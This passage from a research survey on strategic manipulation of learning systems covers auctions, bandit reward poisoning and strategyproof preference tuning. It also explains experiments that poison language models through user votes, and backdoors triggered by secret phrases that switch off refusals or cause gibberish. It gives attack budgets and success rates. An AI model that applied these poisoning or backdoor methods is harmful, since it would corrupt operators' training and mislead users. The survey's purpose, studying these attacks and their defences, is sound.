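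*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) later gave an algorithm whose regret is within a logarithmic factor of this minimum. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) reached the minimum, up to a constant factor, by offering the buyer two options in each round, such as the item for certain or, at a lower price, a slightly smaller chance of getting it. The seller's regret then stays proportional to $T_\gamma$ however long the game lasts, which is impossible with a single take-it-or-leave-it price in each round.

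*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) studies a planner that gives out a scarce resource, such as time on computer chips, within a long-term budget. The usual method adjusts an internal price for the budget after every round. Participants can manipulate that price, for example by asking for less now to make later rounds cheaper. Dai and colleagues freeze the internal price for long periods, charge the winners and occasionally offer the resource at a random price, so that false reports risk an immediate loss. In their simulations of a 1,000-round game, participants who learned by trial and error misreported their needs under the usual method but reported almost truthfully under the new one.

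### Limiting one participant's influence

A learner can also add noise to reduce the effect of any one person's feedback. Under differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data, changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is a change of at most about 1%.

Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, applied techniques from this field to a seller who sets each day's price from past bids. If the seller picks the price that would have earned the most so far, patient bidders never bid above the current price. They bid even less on days when they don't want to buy, which costs them nothing, and the price can fall almost to zero. Huang and colleagues add noise to the record of past bids and set a random price on a small share of days, so a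 bid far from the bidder's true value can be costly.

Ordinary differential privacy isn't enough in a repeated auction because it limits the effect of one bid while treating later bids as fixed. In practice, a bid changes later prices, which change what other people bid. Huang and colleagues proved that their algorithm has a slightly stronger property that covers these indirect effects, provided bidders can't see the results of auctions they didn't join.

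The seller's regret then grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ if the bidders discount the future or if each takes part in only a vanishing share of the rounds. The second condition allows bidders who don't discount at all, and a delay alone is useless against them. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether delays or privacy-based filters work better in general.

### The slower player leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied the same issue by comparing how fast the two sides adapt. If an email provider leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers write messages to get past that filter, so the provider is in effect the leader. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, spammers do better to anticipate how the filter will respond to their messages, so they become the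 leader. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and with a large enough difference in speed, play settles at the Stackelberg outcome with the slower side as leader.

Ride-sharing drivers sometimes log off together so that the pricing algorithm detects a shortage, then return once fares have risen. This works because the algorithm reacts quickly to changes in supply.

But leading isn't always better for the learner. In one of their examples, a company predicts an outcome from a trait that people can exaggerate by up to 2 units. If the company leads, people exaggerate by the full 2 units and the company gives the trait little weight. If the people lead, they exaggerate by only 1 unit, because they foresee that the company would give the trait less weight if they exaggerated more. When the true weight is 1 and the trait varies by about 1 unit, having the people lead instead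 of the company raises the people's gain from 0.4 to 0.5 and reduces the company's avoidable error from 0.4 to 0.25. A developer who slows a system down to take the lead could therefore leave both sides worse off.

### Where the defence fails

Delay does not protect a learner against an optimizer that values future payoffs as much as present ones. With $\gamma = 1$, $T_\gamma$ equals $T$, so by Amin and colleagues' lower bound, every pricing algorithm loses a fixed share of the possible revenue to some buyer. The learner also has to be more patient than the optimizer. Zuo notes that if the seller and the buyer discount at the same rate, the seller cannot do better than posting one fixed price. These are worst-case results, though. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) reports that a learner can still learn effectively from a fully informed, strategic opponent in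 most games.

Amin and colleagues defend the assumption of impatient buyers on the grounds that an advertisement loses value quickly, as one for a film does once the film has opened. But the survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) observes that a few large companies bid on behalf of many advertisers, meet the same seller billions of times a day and can plan for the long term. If such a company discounts by 1% a day and enters a billion auctions a day, its discount per auction is about one part in 100 billion. Under the formula, bringing the limit down to 0.01 then requires a delay of about three trillion auctions, or eight years.

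A learner that underestimates its opponent's patience can also lose badly. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (2026) considers a repeated game in which Alice cuts a cake and Bob picks a share. It proves that if Bob secretly tolerates larger losses than Alice's strategy allows for, he can imitate someone with different tastes and cause her a loss proportional to the length of the game.

The defence also requires that deception leave the user worse off in the current round. A buyer who refuses a good price loses a purchase, but a user who gives a good answer a thumbs-down has already received the answer. If the user's immediate payoff is the same for every rating, every rating is a best immediate response, and the delay formula doesn't restrict which one the user gives.

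People with many accounts also weaken these defences. The delay argument doesn't require a single long-lived participant, as Haghtalab and colleagues note, but it does require every participant to discount the future. The user of an account that disappears after a week seems impatient, but may return under another name and collect the benefit. Noise calibrated to one account also protects less against a group. If one account can change the probability of a result by 1%, a hundred accounts acting together can multiply it by about 2.7. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* (2020) finds that bidders gain little by lying as long as the total number of bids from untruthful bidders stays under a cap. Limiting bids per account doesn't enforce such a cap if one person can open unlimited accounts.

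Slow updates also delay honest corrections. If a learner waits 1,000 rounds between updates, it can't act on an error reported in round 1 until round 1,001. Dai and colleagues call the extra loss from infrequent updates the "price of incentives". In their problem, it raises the growth of regret from about $\sqrt{T}$ to $T^{2/3}$, or from 1,000 to 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They recover the lower rate by predicting demand during the next period, but their proof assumes that the underlying pattern of demand never changes. A developer could exempt urgent reports from the delay, but strategic users would then have a reason to mark false reports as urgent.

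## When the user's feedback is itself the reward

In the games discussed so far, the learner saw its true payoffs. For example, a buyer who overpays for an item has lost the money. But a chatbot that learns from ratings receives only the rating, which the user can choose freely.

### From the game to the rating button

The theory carries over to a system that learns from ratings roughly as follows.

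| In the game | In the AI system |
|---|---|
| Learner's action | The answer the system gives |
| Optimizer's action | The user's rule for rating answers |
| Learner's payoff | The rating |
| Optimizer's payoff | What the answer is worth to the user |
| No counterpart | What the answer is worth to the operator |

The operator, the company that runs the system, may want accurate answers, and it uses ratings as a stand-in for accuracy. The theorems' guarantees cover the learner's payoff, which here is the ratings, not accuracy.

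Suppose one user supplies all the ratings, and the system can give either a sound answer or a slanted one that promotes the user's product. The operator would score the sound answer 0.8 and the slanted one 0.3, but the user always rates the slanted answer 1 and the sound answer 0. If the system learns with low swap regret, it soon gives the slanted answer almost every time. Over 1,000 slanted answers, its swap regret on the ratings is zero, because a sound answer would have earned a lower rating each time. Its swap regret on the operator's scores is 500, because a sound answer would have scored 0.5 higher each time.

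Low swap regret still limits the user to the Stackelberg value $V$, but this limit no longer rules out any outcome. The user can make any answer the learner's best response by rating it highest. If the user's utility depends only on the answer and not on the rating, $V$ is the value of the user's favourite answer, which is the most the user could get in any round. No changing sequence of ratings can beat that, so the system is never manipulable in the strict sense, even though the user can steer it to any answer. This conclusion is deduced from the definitions, not found by experiment, and it assumes that a single user controls all the feedback.

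Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) argue in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that when some clicks or reviews are fake, regret should count only the honest rounds, because the operator doesn't care about pleasing fake reviewers. In their example, one option gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but an adversary swaps the two rewards in a random half of the rounds, so both options appear to have the same average reward. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that plays each option half the time earns about 250 in the honest rounds, where the better option would have earned 500. It also earns about 250 in the corrupted rounds, where the better option would have earned nothing. These differences cancel, so an algorithm such as EXP3 can have almost no regret over all the rounds while losing half of what it could have earned from honest users.

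### Feedback that costs something

Some kinds of false feedback hurt the user who gives them. A seller who buys its own product to raise its ranking pays the shop's commission every time. Someone who wants a coding assistant to learn a bad habit has to keep the bad edit, at least until the system has recorded it. False signals like these lower the user's payoff in the current round, which the delay defence requires, but a false thumbs-up doesn't lower it.

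The effort needed to send a signal depends on who sends it. Watching a long video takes up a person's evening, but a program can play thousands at once. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes bots that run searches to bring up a competitor's advertisement and then don't click on it, to make it seem unpopular.

Even when feedback requires users to give something up, it can also be honest and mislead the operator. A purchase shows that someone wanted the product but doesn't show that the description was accurate, and a programmer may keep an edit without noticing the bug in it.

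### Poisoning a bandit's rewards

Feedback poisoning means giving false or selective feedback to change what a system learns. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) works out how little poisoning an attacker needs against two common bandit algorithms. Each option has a fixed average reward, unknown to both the algorithm and the attacker. The attacker sees the algorithm's choice and the resulting reward, and can change the reward before the algorithm records it. The attacker's goal is to make the algorithm choose a target option, which can be any except the best one, in almost every round.

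When the algorithm tries an option other than the target, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to keep the option's recorded average safely below the target's, and it leaves the target's own rewards unchanged. The total change stays small because a good algorithm rarely returns to options that look bad. One of the two algorithms, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the option with the highest average so far and occasionally picks at random. If it picks at random with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, it makes about 10 random choices in the first 10,000 rounds and about 14 in the first million. The attacker has to act only in some of those rounds, so the total change grows with the logarithm of $T$. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a change in almost every round.

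In a simulation with two options, epsilon-greedy chose the worse one 6 times in 10,000 rounds without the attack and 9,994 times with it. The other algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), favours options it has tried less often. Under attack, it chose the worse option in all but 2 of 10 million rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) later reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB over $T$ rounds to about $\sqrt{\log T}$.

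These attacks exploit the details of each algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) describes an attack that works even when the attacker doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. The attacker estimates each option's average from the original rewards, then lowers every reward from a non-target option by slightly more than that option's estimated lead over the target. The target then appears to be the best option, so any algorithm that is good at finding the best option will find it. Liu and Shroff prove that the attack succeeds against every algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically, and that the total change to the rewards also grows only logarithmically.

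Slower updates don't prevent this kind of attack. Liu and Shroff also consider a news site that collects clicks all day and retrains its recommender at night. An attacker with access to the stored data can compute the smallest set of changes that will put a chosen article on top the next morning. They simulated 1,000 attacks, each with five options, 1,000 stored rewards and the worst option as the target, and all of them succeeded. The changes were less than 10% of the size of the original rewards against epsilon-greedy, and less than 2% against UCB. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) applies the same kind of attack to recommenders that take the visitor's characteristics into account. The attacker chooses both the option and the type of visitor who will see it.

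Jun and colleagues let an attacker make a single change of any size, but a rating must stay within its scale. This limit most hinders an attacker who starts late. If an answer already has 1,000 honest ratings averaging 0.9, the attacker needs more than 800 ratings of zero to bring the average below 0.5.

The attackers in these papers also have unusual access, since they can alter everyone's feedback. Jun and colleagues imagine an attacker inside a company's data pipeline, at the point where the software matches rewards to choices. But when a system learns only from one user's ratings, that user has the same power without breaking into anything, because they read each answer and then set its reward.

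### Learners that tolerate some false feedback

In a system with many users, a hostile user controls only some of the feedback. Lykouris and colleagues designed a bandit algorithm for this case. They measure the tampering by $C$, the sum over all rounds of the largest change the hostile user made to any option's reward in that round. The algorithm doesn't need $C$ as an input.

Ordinary algorithms are fragile because they draw conclusions early. One standard method tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any that fall clearly behind, so an adversary who corrupts the first few rounds can get the best option dropped. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of this method at different speeds. A copy used in only one round out of 100 receives, on average, one hundredth of the corruption. Slower copies take longer to reach conclusions but are more reliable, and their conclusions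 can override those of the faster ones.

Gupta and colleagues found a simpler method with a better guarantee. Their algorithm works in periods of increasing length and never drops an option completely. It plays each option less often the further that option trailed in the previous period, and it ignores all older data. The effect of a burst of false feedback therefore fades. With $K$ options, where option $i$ is worse than the best by $\Delta_i$ on average, the regret is at most about

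$$KC + \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. In the earlier bound, $KC$ multiplies the sum instead of being added to it. With ten options, nine of them worse by 0.05, and $C = 100$, the earlier bound comes to 180,000 and the new one to 1,180.

The constants matter in practice, however. With ten options, a million rounds and 99% confidence, the algorithm chooses among the options at random for the entire first period, which lasts about 120,000 rounds.

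These guarantees are compatible with Liu and Shroff's result that every efficient algorithm is vulnerable, because the papers count the adversary's changes differently. Liu and Shroff's attacker sees the learner's choice before acting, and only the rewards it actually changes count. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary must fix its changes before the learner chooses, and a change counts even if the learner picks something else. Keeping the best option's reward low throughout the game would then make $C$ proportional to $T$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

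Hostile visitors to a shared system fit the model of Lykouris and colleagues. A visitor can decide, before seeing the answer, to give the target 1 and everything else 0, and each visit adds at most 1 to $C$. The guarantee is therefore useful if there are few hostile ratings. But Gupta and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep its regret below a fixed fraction of $C$ in every case. If hostile users supply a constant share of the ratings, $C$ grows in proportion to $T$, and regret can too.

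Later papers extend the approach to other kinds of feedback. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists existing versions for pairwise comparisons, the usual format in preference tuning, and for groups of learners that share data. It adds a new version for ranked lists.

### How many false ratings it takes

A simple calculation shows how large a hostile share has to be. Suppose honest users rate the best answer 0.05 higher than the target on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hostile users rate the best answer 0 and the target 1, and they supply a share $h$ of the ratings. The system averages everything, so the best answer's lead is

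$$0.05\,(1-h) - h.$$

The lead turns negative once $h$ exceeds $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.8%. For any honest lead $d$, the threshold is $d/(1+d)$.

| Honest users' average lead for the best answer | Hostile share that reverses the ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 0.20 | 16.7% |
| 0.50 | 33.3% |

On a question with a million ratings, 4.8% is about 48,000. On an obscure question with ratings from only 40 people, two hostile accounts are enough to cancel the best answer's lead, because the 38 honest users give it a combined lead of 1.9 points and the two hostile ones take away 2. The 4.8% threshold is a share of ratings, not users. If only one honest user in 100 rates, while hostile users always do, about one hostile account for every 2,000 honest ones is enough.

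A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem. If the feedback consists of anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, hostile users whose share exceeds the threshold produce the same data as honest users who prefer the target. The operator needs other information to tell the two apart, such as which account each vote came from. With a language model, ratings of one answer can also change its answers to other questions, and experiments have tested how far such effects spread.

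### Shared and personal systems

When many people share a model, those who care about what other users see have the strongest incentive to send false ratings. Someone who wants shorter answers from a model with a million users has little reason to send them, because one person's ratings barely change the model and they benefit only in their own conversations. A company that wants the model to recommend its product gains every time the model recommends it to any user.

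In a personal system, the ratings change only what the rater gets later. A false rating usually hurts the rater, since someone who rates bad recipes highly will get more of them. The user and the operator can still want different things. A student may reward a tutoring program for giving away answers, and a lonely user may reward constant flattery. The student's ratings would accurately reflect what the student wants, and the system would have no others to learn from.

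### Misreporting to one's own agent

Users can also have a reason to lie to their own AI system when it deals with other people's systems. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who each tell a software agent what they want, then leave it to play a repeated game against other users' agents. Each agent uses a no-regret algorithm and treats its user's report as true. For example, an advertiser might tell a bidding program what a click is worth.

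The two-by-two game with $V = 2.5$ shows how a false report can help. If both players let agents play for them and report their payoffs truthfully, the agents settle on the Nash equilibrium, Up and Left, and the optimizer earns 1.

Suppose the optimizer instead tells its agent that Down earns 9 against Left, when it earns 0. The agent now prefers Down against Left and Up against Right. The other agent prefers Left against Up and Right against Down, so neither settles on one action. Their average play approaches the only equilibrium of the reported game, in which the optimizer's agent plays Up half the time and the other plays Left one time in nine. The optimizer's true average payoff is about 2.28. Reporting 100 instead of 9 raises it to 2.48.

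The false report serves as a commitment. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with an action that is always best, as Up is here, gains by misreporting whenever the Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful one. The result assumes that the player can misreport enough of the payoffs.

In the main economic example, two firms each decide how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and both firms have a production cost of 1/2 per unit. Each firm reports its cost to its own agent, and the agents learn how much to produce.

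| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

If only firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces more than it would under an honest report, the other agent produces less, and firm 1 earns more. The quantities are the same as if firm 1 had publicly committed to its output first. But firm 2 has the same incentive to understate its cost. When both firms choose their best false reports, they produce more and earn less than if both had reported honestly, and their customers benefit from the lower price.

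Rules that encourage people to be honest may not do so when people act through learning agents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly does best to bid the item's true value to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) found in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* that people who bid through learning agents can gain by misreporting that value to their own agents. In first-price auctions, where direct bidders normally bid less than the item is worth to them, people do best to tell their agents the true value.

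### Making honest ratings pay

A rule for combining reports is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Averaging isn't strategyproof. Suppose three people estimate the probability that one response is better than another. Two say 0.5, and the third believes it is 0.7. If the third person reports honestly, the average is 0.57, but if they report 1, it rises to 0.67, which is closer to the 0.7 they believe.

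Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give more weight to labelers, the people who rate a model's outputs, when their ratings prove accurate. After each round the system finds out which response really was better and records this as $p = 1$ or $p = 0$. A labeler who reported $r$ then has their weight multiplied by

$$1 - \alpha\,(r-p)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. A labeler who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the expected weight after 50 such rounds is 0.35 for honest reports and 0.22 for exaggerated ones. Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximizes a labeler's expected weight and that the system's regret, measured against the most accurate labeler, grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. With plain averaging or the median, it can grow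 in proportion to $T$.

The proof assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible for its own sake. A strategic user more likely wants a particular answer, and could rate honestly for months to build up weight, then use it on the one question they care about.

The system also has to find out the truth. In the 2024 paper, it learns this from customers' experience, but if customers can lie too, the same problem arises with them. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the method to questions such as whether a road was congested, which a platform can later check against road sensor data. They extend the guarantee to rounds with only one worker's report and show that the method tolerates limited error in the checks. Sensors can't check answers to questions of taste, and Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing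 tasks lack this kind of verification.

Another option is to pay users for honest feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes in which honest reports earn the most, including peer prediction, which can work even when nobody can observe the truth directly. But paying for every thumbs-up would be cumbersome, and the payment has to outweigh whatever the user stands to gain from changing the system.

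### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who care about what the finished model does. They prove that two recent methods for learning from people with differing preferences aren't strategyproof. In one, Pessimistic Social Welfare, the developer estimates what each labeler values from that labeler's comparisons between responses, rather than pooling everyone's comparisons as in ordinary preference tuning. The developer then trains the model to maximize the total value across labelers.

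One example has two labelers and two possible answers. The answers have two features, which we can call formality and humour. Answer A scores 1/2 on each, and answer B scores 3/4 on formality and 0 on humour. Labeler 1 cares only about formality, and labeler 2 cares only about humour.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to labeler 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Value to labeler 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
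| Total if labeler 1 pretends to dislike humour | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When the labelers report honestly, the model learns to give answer A. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike humour as strongly as labeler 2 likes it, the model learns to give answer B, and labeler 1 gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic labeler among many can make this method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

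With $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total value. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed alternatives. Picking the voter at random doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of 100 people values their own favourite at 1, everyone else's favourite at 0 and a shared compromise at 0.99. Following a random person gives a total value of 1, while the compromise would give 99.

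Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by adding an assumption and accepting approximate strategyproofness. Their method estimates how much each labeler values each feature and takes the median for each feature separately. Suppose three labelers value humour at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The third would like the model to be funnier, but reporting 5 instead of 0.9 leaves the median at 0.5. To allow for estimation errors, the method chooses the model with the highest worst-case score across the plausible medians. Some incentive to lie remains, but the bound on it halves each time the number of comparisons per labeler quadruples.

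The added assumption is that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The example with formality and humour violates it, because there the model can gain formality only by giving up humour. The method also needs a great deal of data. With $k$ labelers, $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each labeler, the guaranteed shortfall from the best average value is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

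again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors and assuming that the comparisons cover the relevant answers well. With 100 labelers and 10 features, the second term falls to 0.1 only after 10 million comparisons from each labeler. The method may do better than this bound in practice.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They prove that two simple rules are strategyproof if each person's value for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. The first rule follows a randomly chosen person, and a single model can reproduce its average effect. The second holds a separate vote on each question between two possible responses. Exaggerating doesn't help in these votes because only the direction of a vote counts, but this also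 means that 51 people with a slight preference can outvote 49 with a strong one.

A strategyproof rule removes the reason to misreport a preference, but a company that wants the model to promote its product can vote for that honestly from many accounts. If honest users favour the better response by 52% to 48%, hostile accounts casting just under 4% of the votes are enough to reverse the majority. Under the random rule, the same accounts would decide the outcome about 4% of the time.

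## Experiments on language models

Researchers have measured how far the effects of a few votes spread through a language model's answers, mostly on small open models that they could retrain.

### Poisoning a model with requests and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studies an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user, who can type requests and vote answers up or down but can't write the answers or edit the training data. The attacker words a request so that the model sometimes gives the false answer the attacker wants and sometimes its ordinary answer, then votes up only the false one. When the company next trains the model on users' votes, the model may learn to prefer the false answer even when other people ask a normal question.

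Most of the tests used Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The training set contained 2,000 rated answers. The attack supplied 200 of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The training method was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a form of preference tuning that needs only single up or down votes. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, KTO compares the current model $\pi$ with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

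$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Training raises $r$ for upvoted answers and lowers it for downvoted ones. This effect weakens as $r$ moves far from a baseline, which limits how much a single example can change the model.

Hillel and colleagues then gave the models two tests. In the multiple-choice test, a model chose between the attacker's answer and a sound one. In the open-ended test, it answered in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer showed signs of the poison.

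| What the attacker wanted | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | From 5% to 51% or 65% | Almost no effect |
| Belief in false financial news | From 34% to about 81% | Almost no effect |
| Insecure code | Up to 53% | 60% |

A model with no preference would choose the false answer half the time, so the 51% means that training removed the model's preference for the truth without creating one for the falsehood. The figure rose to 65% when the attacker's requests also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of their abilities would have missed the attack.

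The open-ended results are much weaker. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, and the models still answered questions about the invented animals and the false news much as they had before training. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 affected only 16% of answers. For insecure code, 200 poisoned examples were enough to make the model use a setting that turns off a security check on a web connection more often. The model could already write this setting, so the votes only had to make it more common.

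Preference tuning can plant a new claim in open-ended answers if the attacker has more access. When the researchers put the false claims straight into the training data as answers to plain questions, the model chose them in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. An ordinary user has to draw the claim out of the model with an unusual request, and the model seems to learn the claim partly as a response to such requests. (The comparison between the two kinds of test isn't exact, because the models for the open-ended tests trained at a fifth of the learning rate and went through the data three times instead of once.)

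The attack's success also depends on the training method. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap in $r$ between them. Hillel and colleagues report that DPO, trained on the same data about the invented animals, produced an effect of 11% in the multiple-choice test, relative to the model before training, and poison in 5% of open-ended answers. They call this comparable to the KTO results, but 11% is far below KTO's 51% or 65%.

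Hillel and colleagues tested only the first step of the attack on GPT-5, which gave the attacker's answer in 43% of trials. They didn't retrain GPT-5, and they simulated the feedback logs instead of voting through a live service, so they didn't test the full attack on a commercial system. A real company might limit the votes it uses from each account or discard odd requests, and outsiders can't easily find out whether it does.

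### Why a small share can be enough

In the false-news tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. A hundred poisoned examples had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when the training set also contained 10,000 clean examples.

In the previous section's calculation, hostile users with 1% of the ratings could overturn only a tiny honest lead, but everyone rated the same answers. Here the clean examples came from a general-purpose collection and had little to do with the false headlines, so the attacker supplied practically all the votes on that subject. This may explain why the attack had more effect. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the clean ones push it in unrelated directions and don't cancel the effect.

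The experiments didn't include honest users who asked the same questions and voted for the true answers. Many people would ask a real chatbot about the stock market, and their votes might well outweigh the attacker's. The result is a better guide to what would happen with obscure subjects, on which hardly anyone else votes.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with an attacker who writes training documents instead of voting. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a secret phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250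 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B, to obey harmful requests that contained a secret phrase. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again made little difference, probably because ordinary text doesn't contain the secret phrase and so doesn't contradict the attack. But in one test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They didn't find out whether poison from a model's initial training would survive the safety training that companies do before release.

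Earlier attacks on preference data usually gave the attacker more power. Hillel and colleagues point out that these studies typically let the attacker control both the request and the answer. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human comparisons used to train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, so that a secret phrase switched off the finished model's refusals. Pathmanathan and colleagues later found that DPO was easier to poison than PPO, a method that trains on a reward model's scores. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) adds that a false comparison's effect on the finished model is harder to predict than that of a false numerical reward. The attackers in the bandit papers could calculate how much to change each reward, but an attacker who votes on a language model's answers has to rely more on trial and error.

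### Poison spread over several updates

These experiments train a model on a fixed dataset that the attacker prepared. They show that feedback can steer a model, but not that the model is manipulable in the strict sense, because the attacker cannot vary the feedback from one update to the next.

The timing of poisoned data also seems to matter. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents in each training step and found that the attack needed more documents in total when each step contained more of them. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

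Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned two successive stages of training. The first stage taught the model from example answers, and the second used DPO. The attacker wanted a secret phrase to make the model comply with harmful requests. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the results depended on how the attacker divided the poison:

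| Poisoned share, first stage | Poisoned share, second stage | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning the first stage achieved nothing by itself because the clean second stage suppressed its effect, but it made poisoning the second stage more effective. The difference between poisoning one stage and poisoning both was larger when the second stage used PPO. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons and poisoning the first stage each had almost no effect alone, but together they largely succeeded on the bigger models. Even the combined attack failed on the smallest model.

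This resembles the optimizer's plan in the three-action game, where the first half brings no gain but makes a gain possible in the second half. However, Sanderson and colleagues' attacker prepares the data for both stages in advance and doesn't react to what the model has learned. The two stages also use different kinds of training, whereas a company that learns from its users repeats the same kind of update many times. The advantage of dividing a "1.5% budget" between the stages is hard to interpret, because the first stage's percentage is a share of 4,500 example refusals and the second's is a share of a separate set of comparisons.

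Unlike mean-based learners, language models also seem to give old feedback less weight than new feedback. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, clean later training almost completely hid the effect of earlier poison. The optimizer would then have less of a lag to exploit. But the early poison left some trace, since poison in the later stage could bring the behaviour back.

A model's weights can also be updated during a conversation. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that a planned series of messages weakened a model's safeguards more when the weights were updated after each message than when they stayed fixed. However, an existing filter flagged every such series before it ended.

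Models can change substantially over successive releases without any attacker. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on user-curated outputs of the previous one. On planning problems, the later models found much longer plans than the first. They show that this loop amounts to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward that depends on the outputs people keep. Because nobody has to specify this reward, a developer may not notice what it favours. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) adds an attacker to a similar loop, in a mathematical model where a system learns one task after another. Its defence works if the share of tasks the attacker poisons shrinks as the number of tasks grows.

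A direct test of manipulation would retrain a model several times, let the attacker choose each batch of votes after trying the latest version, and compare the attacker's total gain with that from the best fixed voting rule using the same number of votes. None of these experiments makes that comparison. If one attacker controlled all the votes and cared only about the model's answers, then by the argument in the previous section, changing the votes over time would probably bring no lasting advantage. An advantage seems more likely when votes are scarce or take money or effort to cast, because the attacker then has to decide when to use them.

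### Language models as no-regret players

A language model that learns only from its context is easy to test as a player in a repeated game. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4 and several other models from that period. Before each round, they gave the model the past payoffs of every action and asked it to assign a probability to each action. They didn't tell it how to use the history or ask it to minimize regret.

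In most of the tests, the models' regret per round fell over time. Some tests used random payoffs or payoffs that followed a trend, and others had several models play repeated games against one another. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms.

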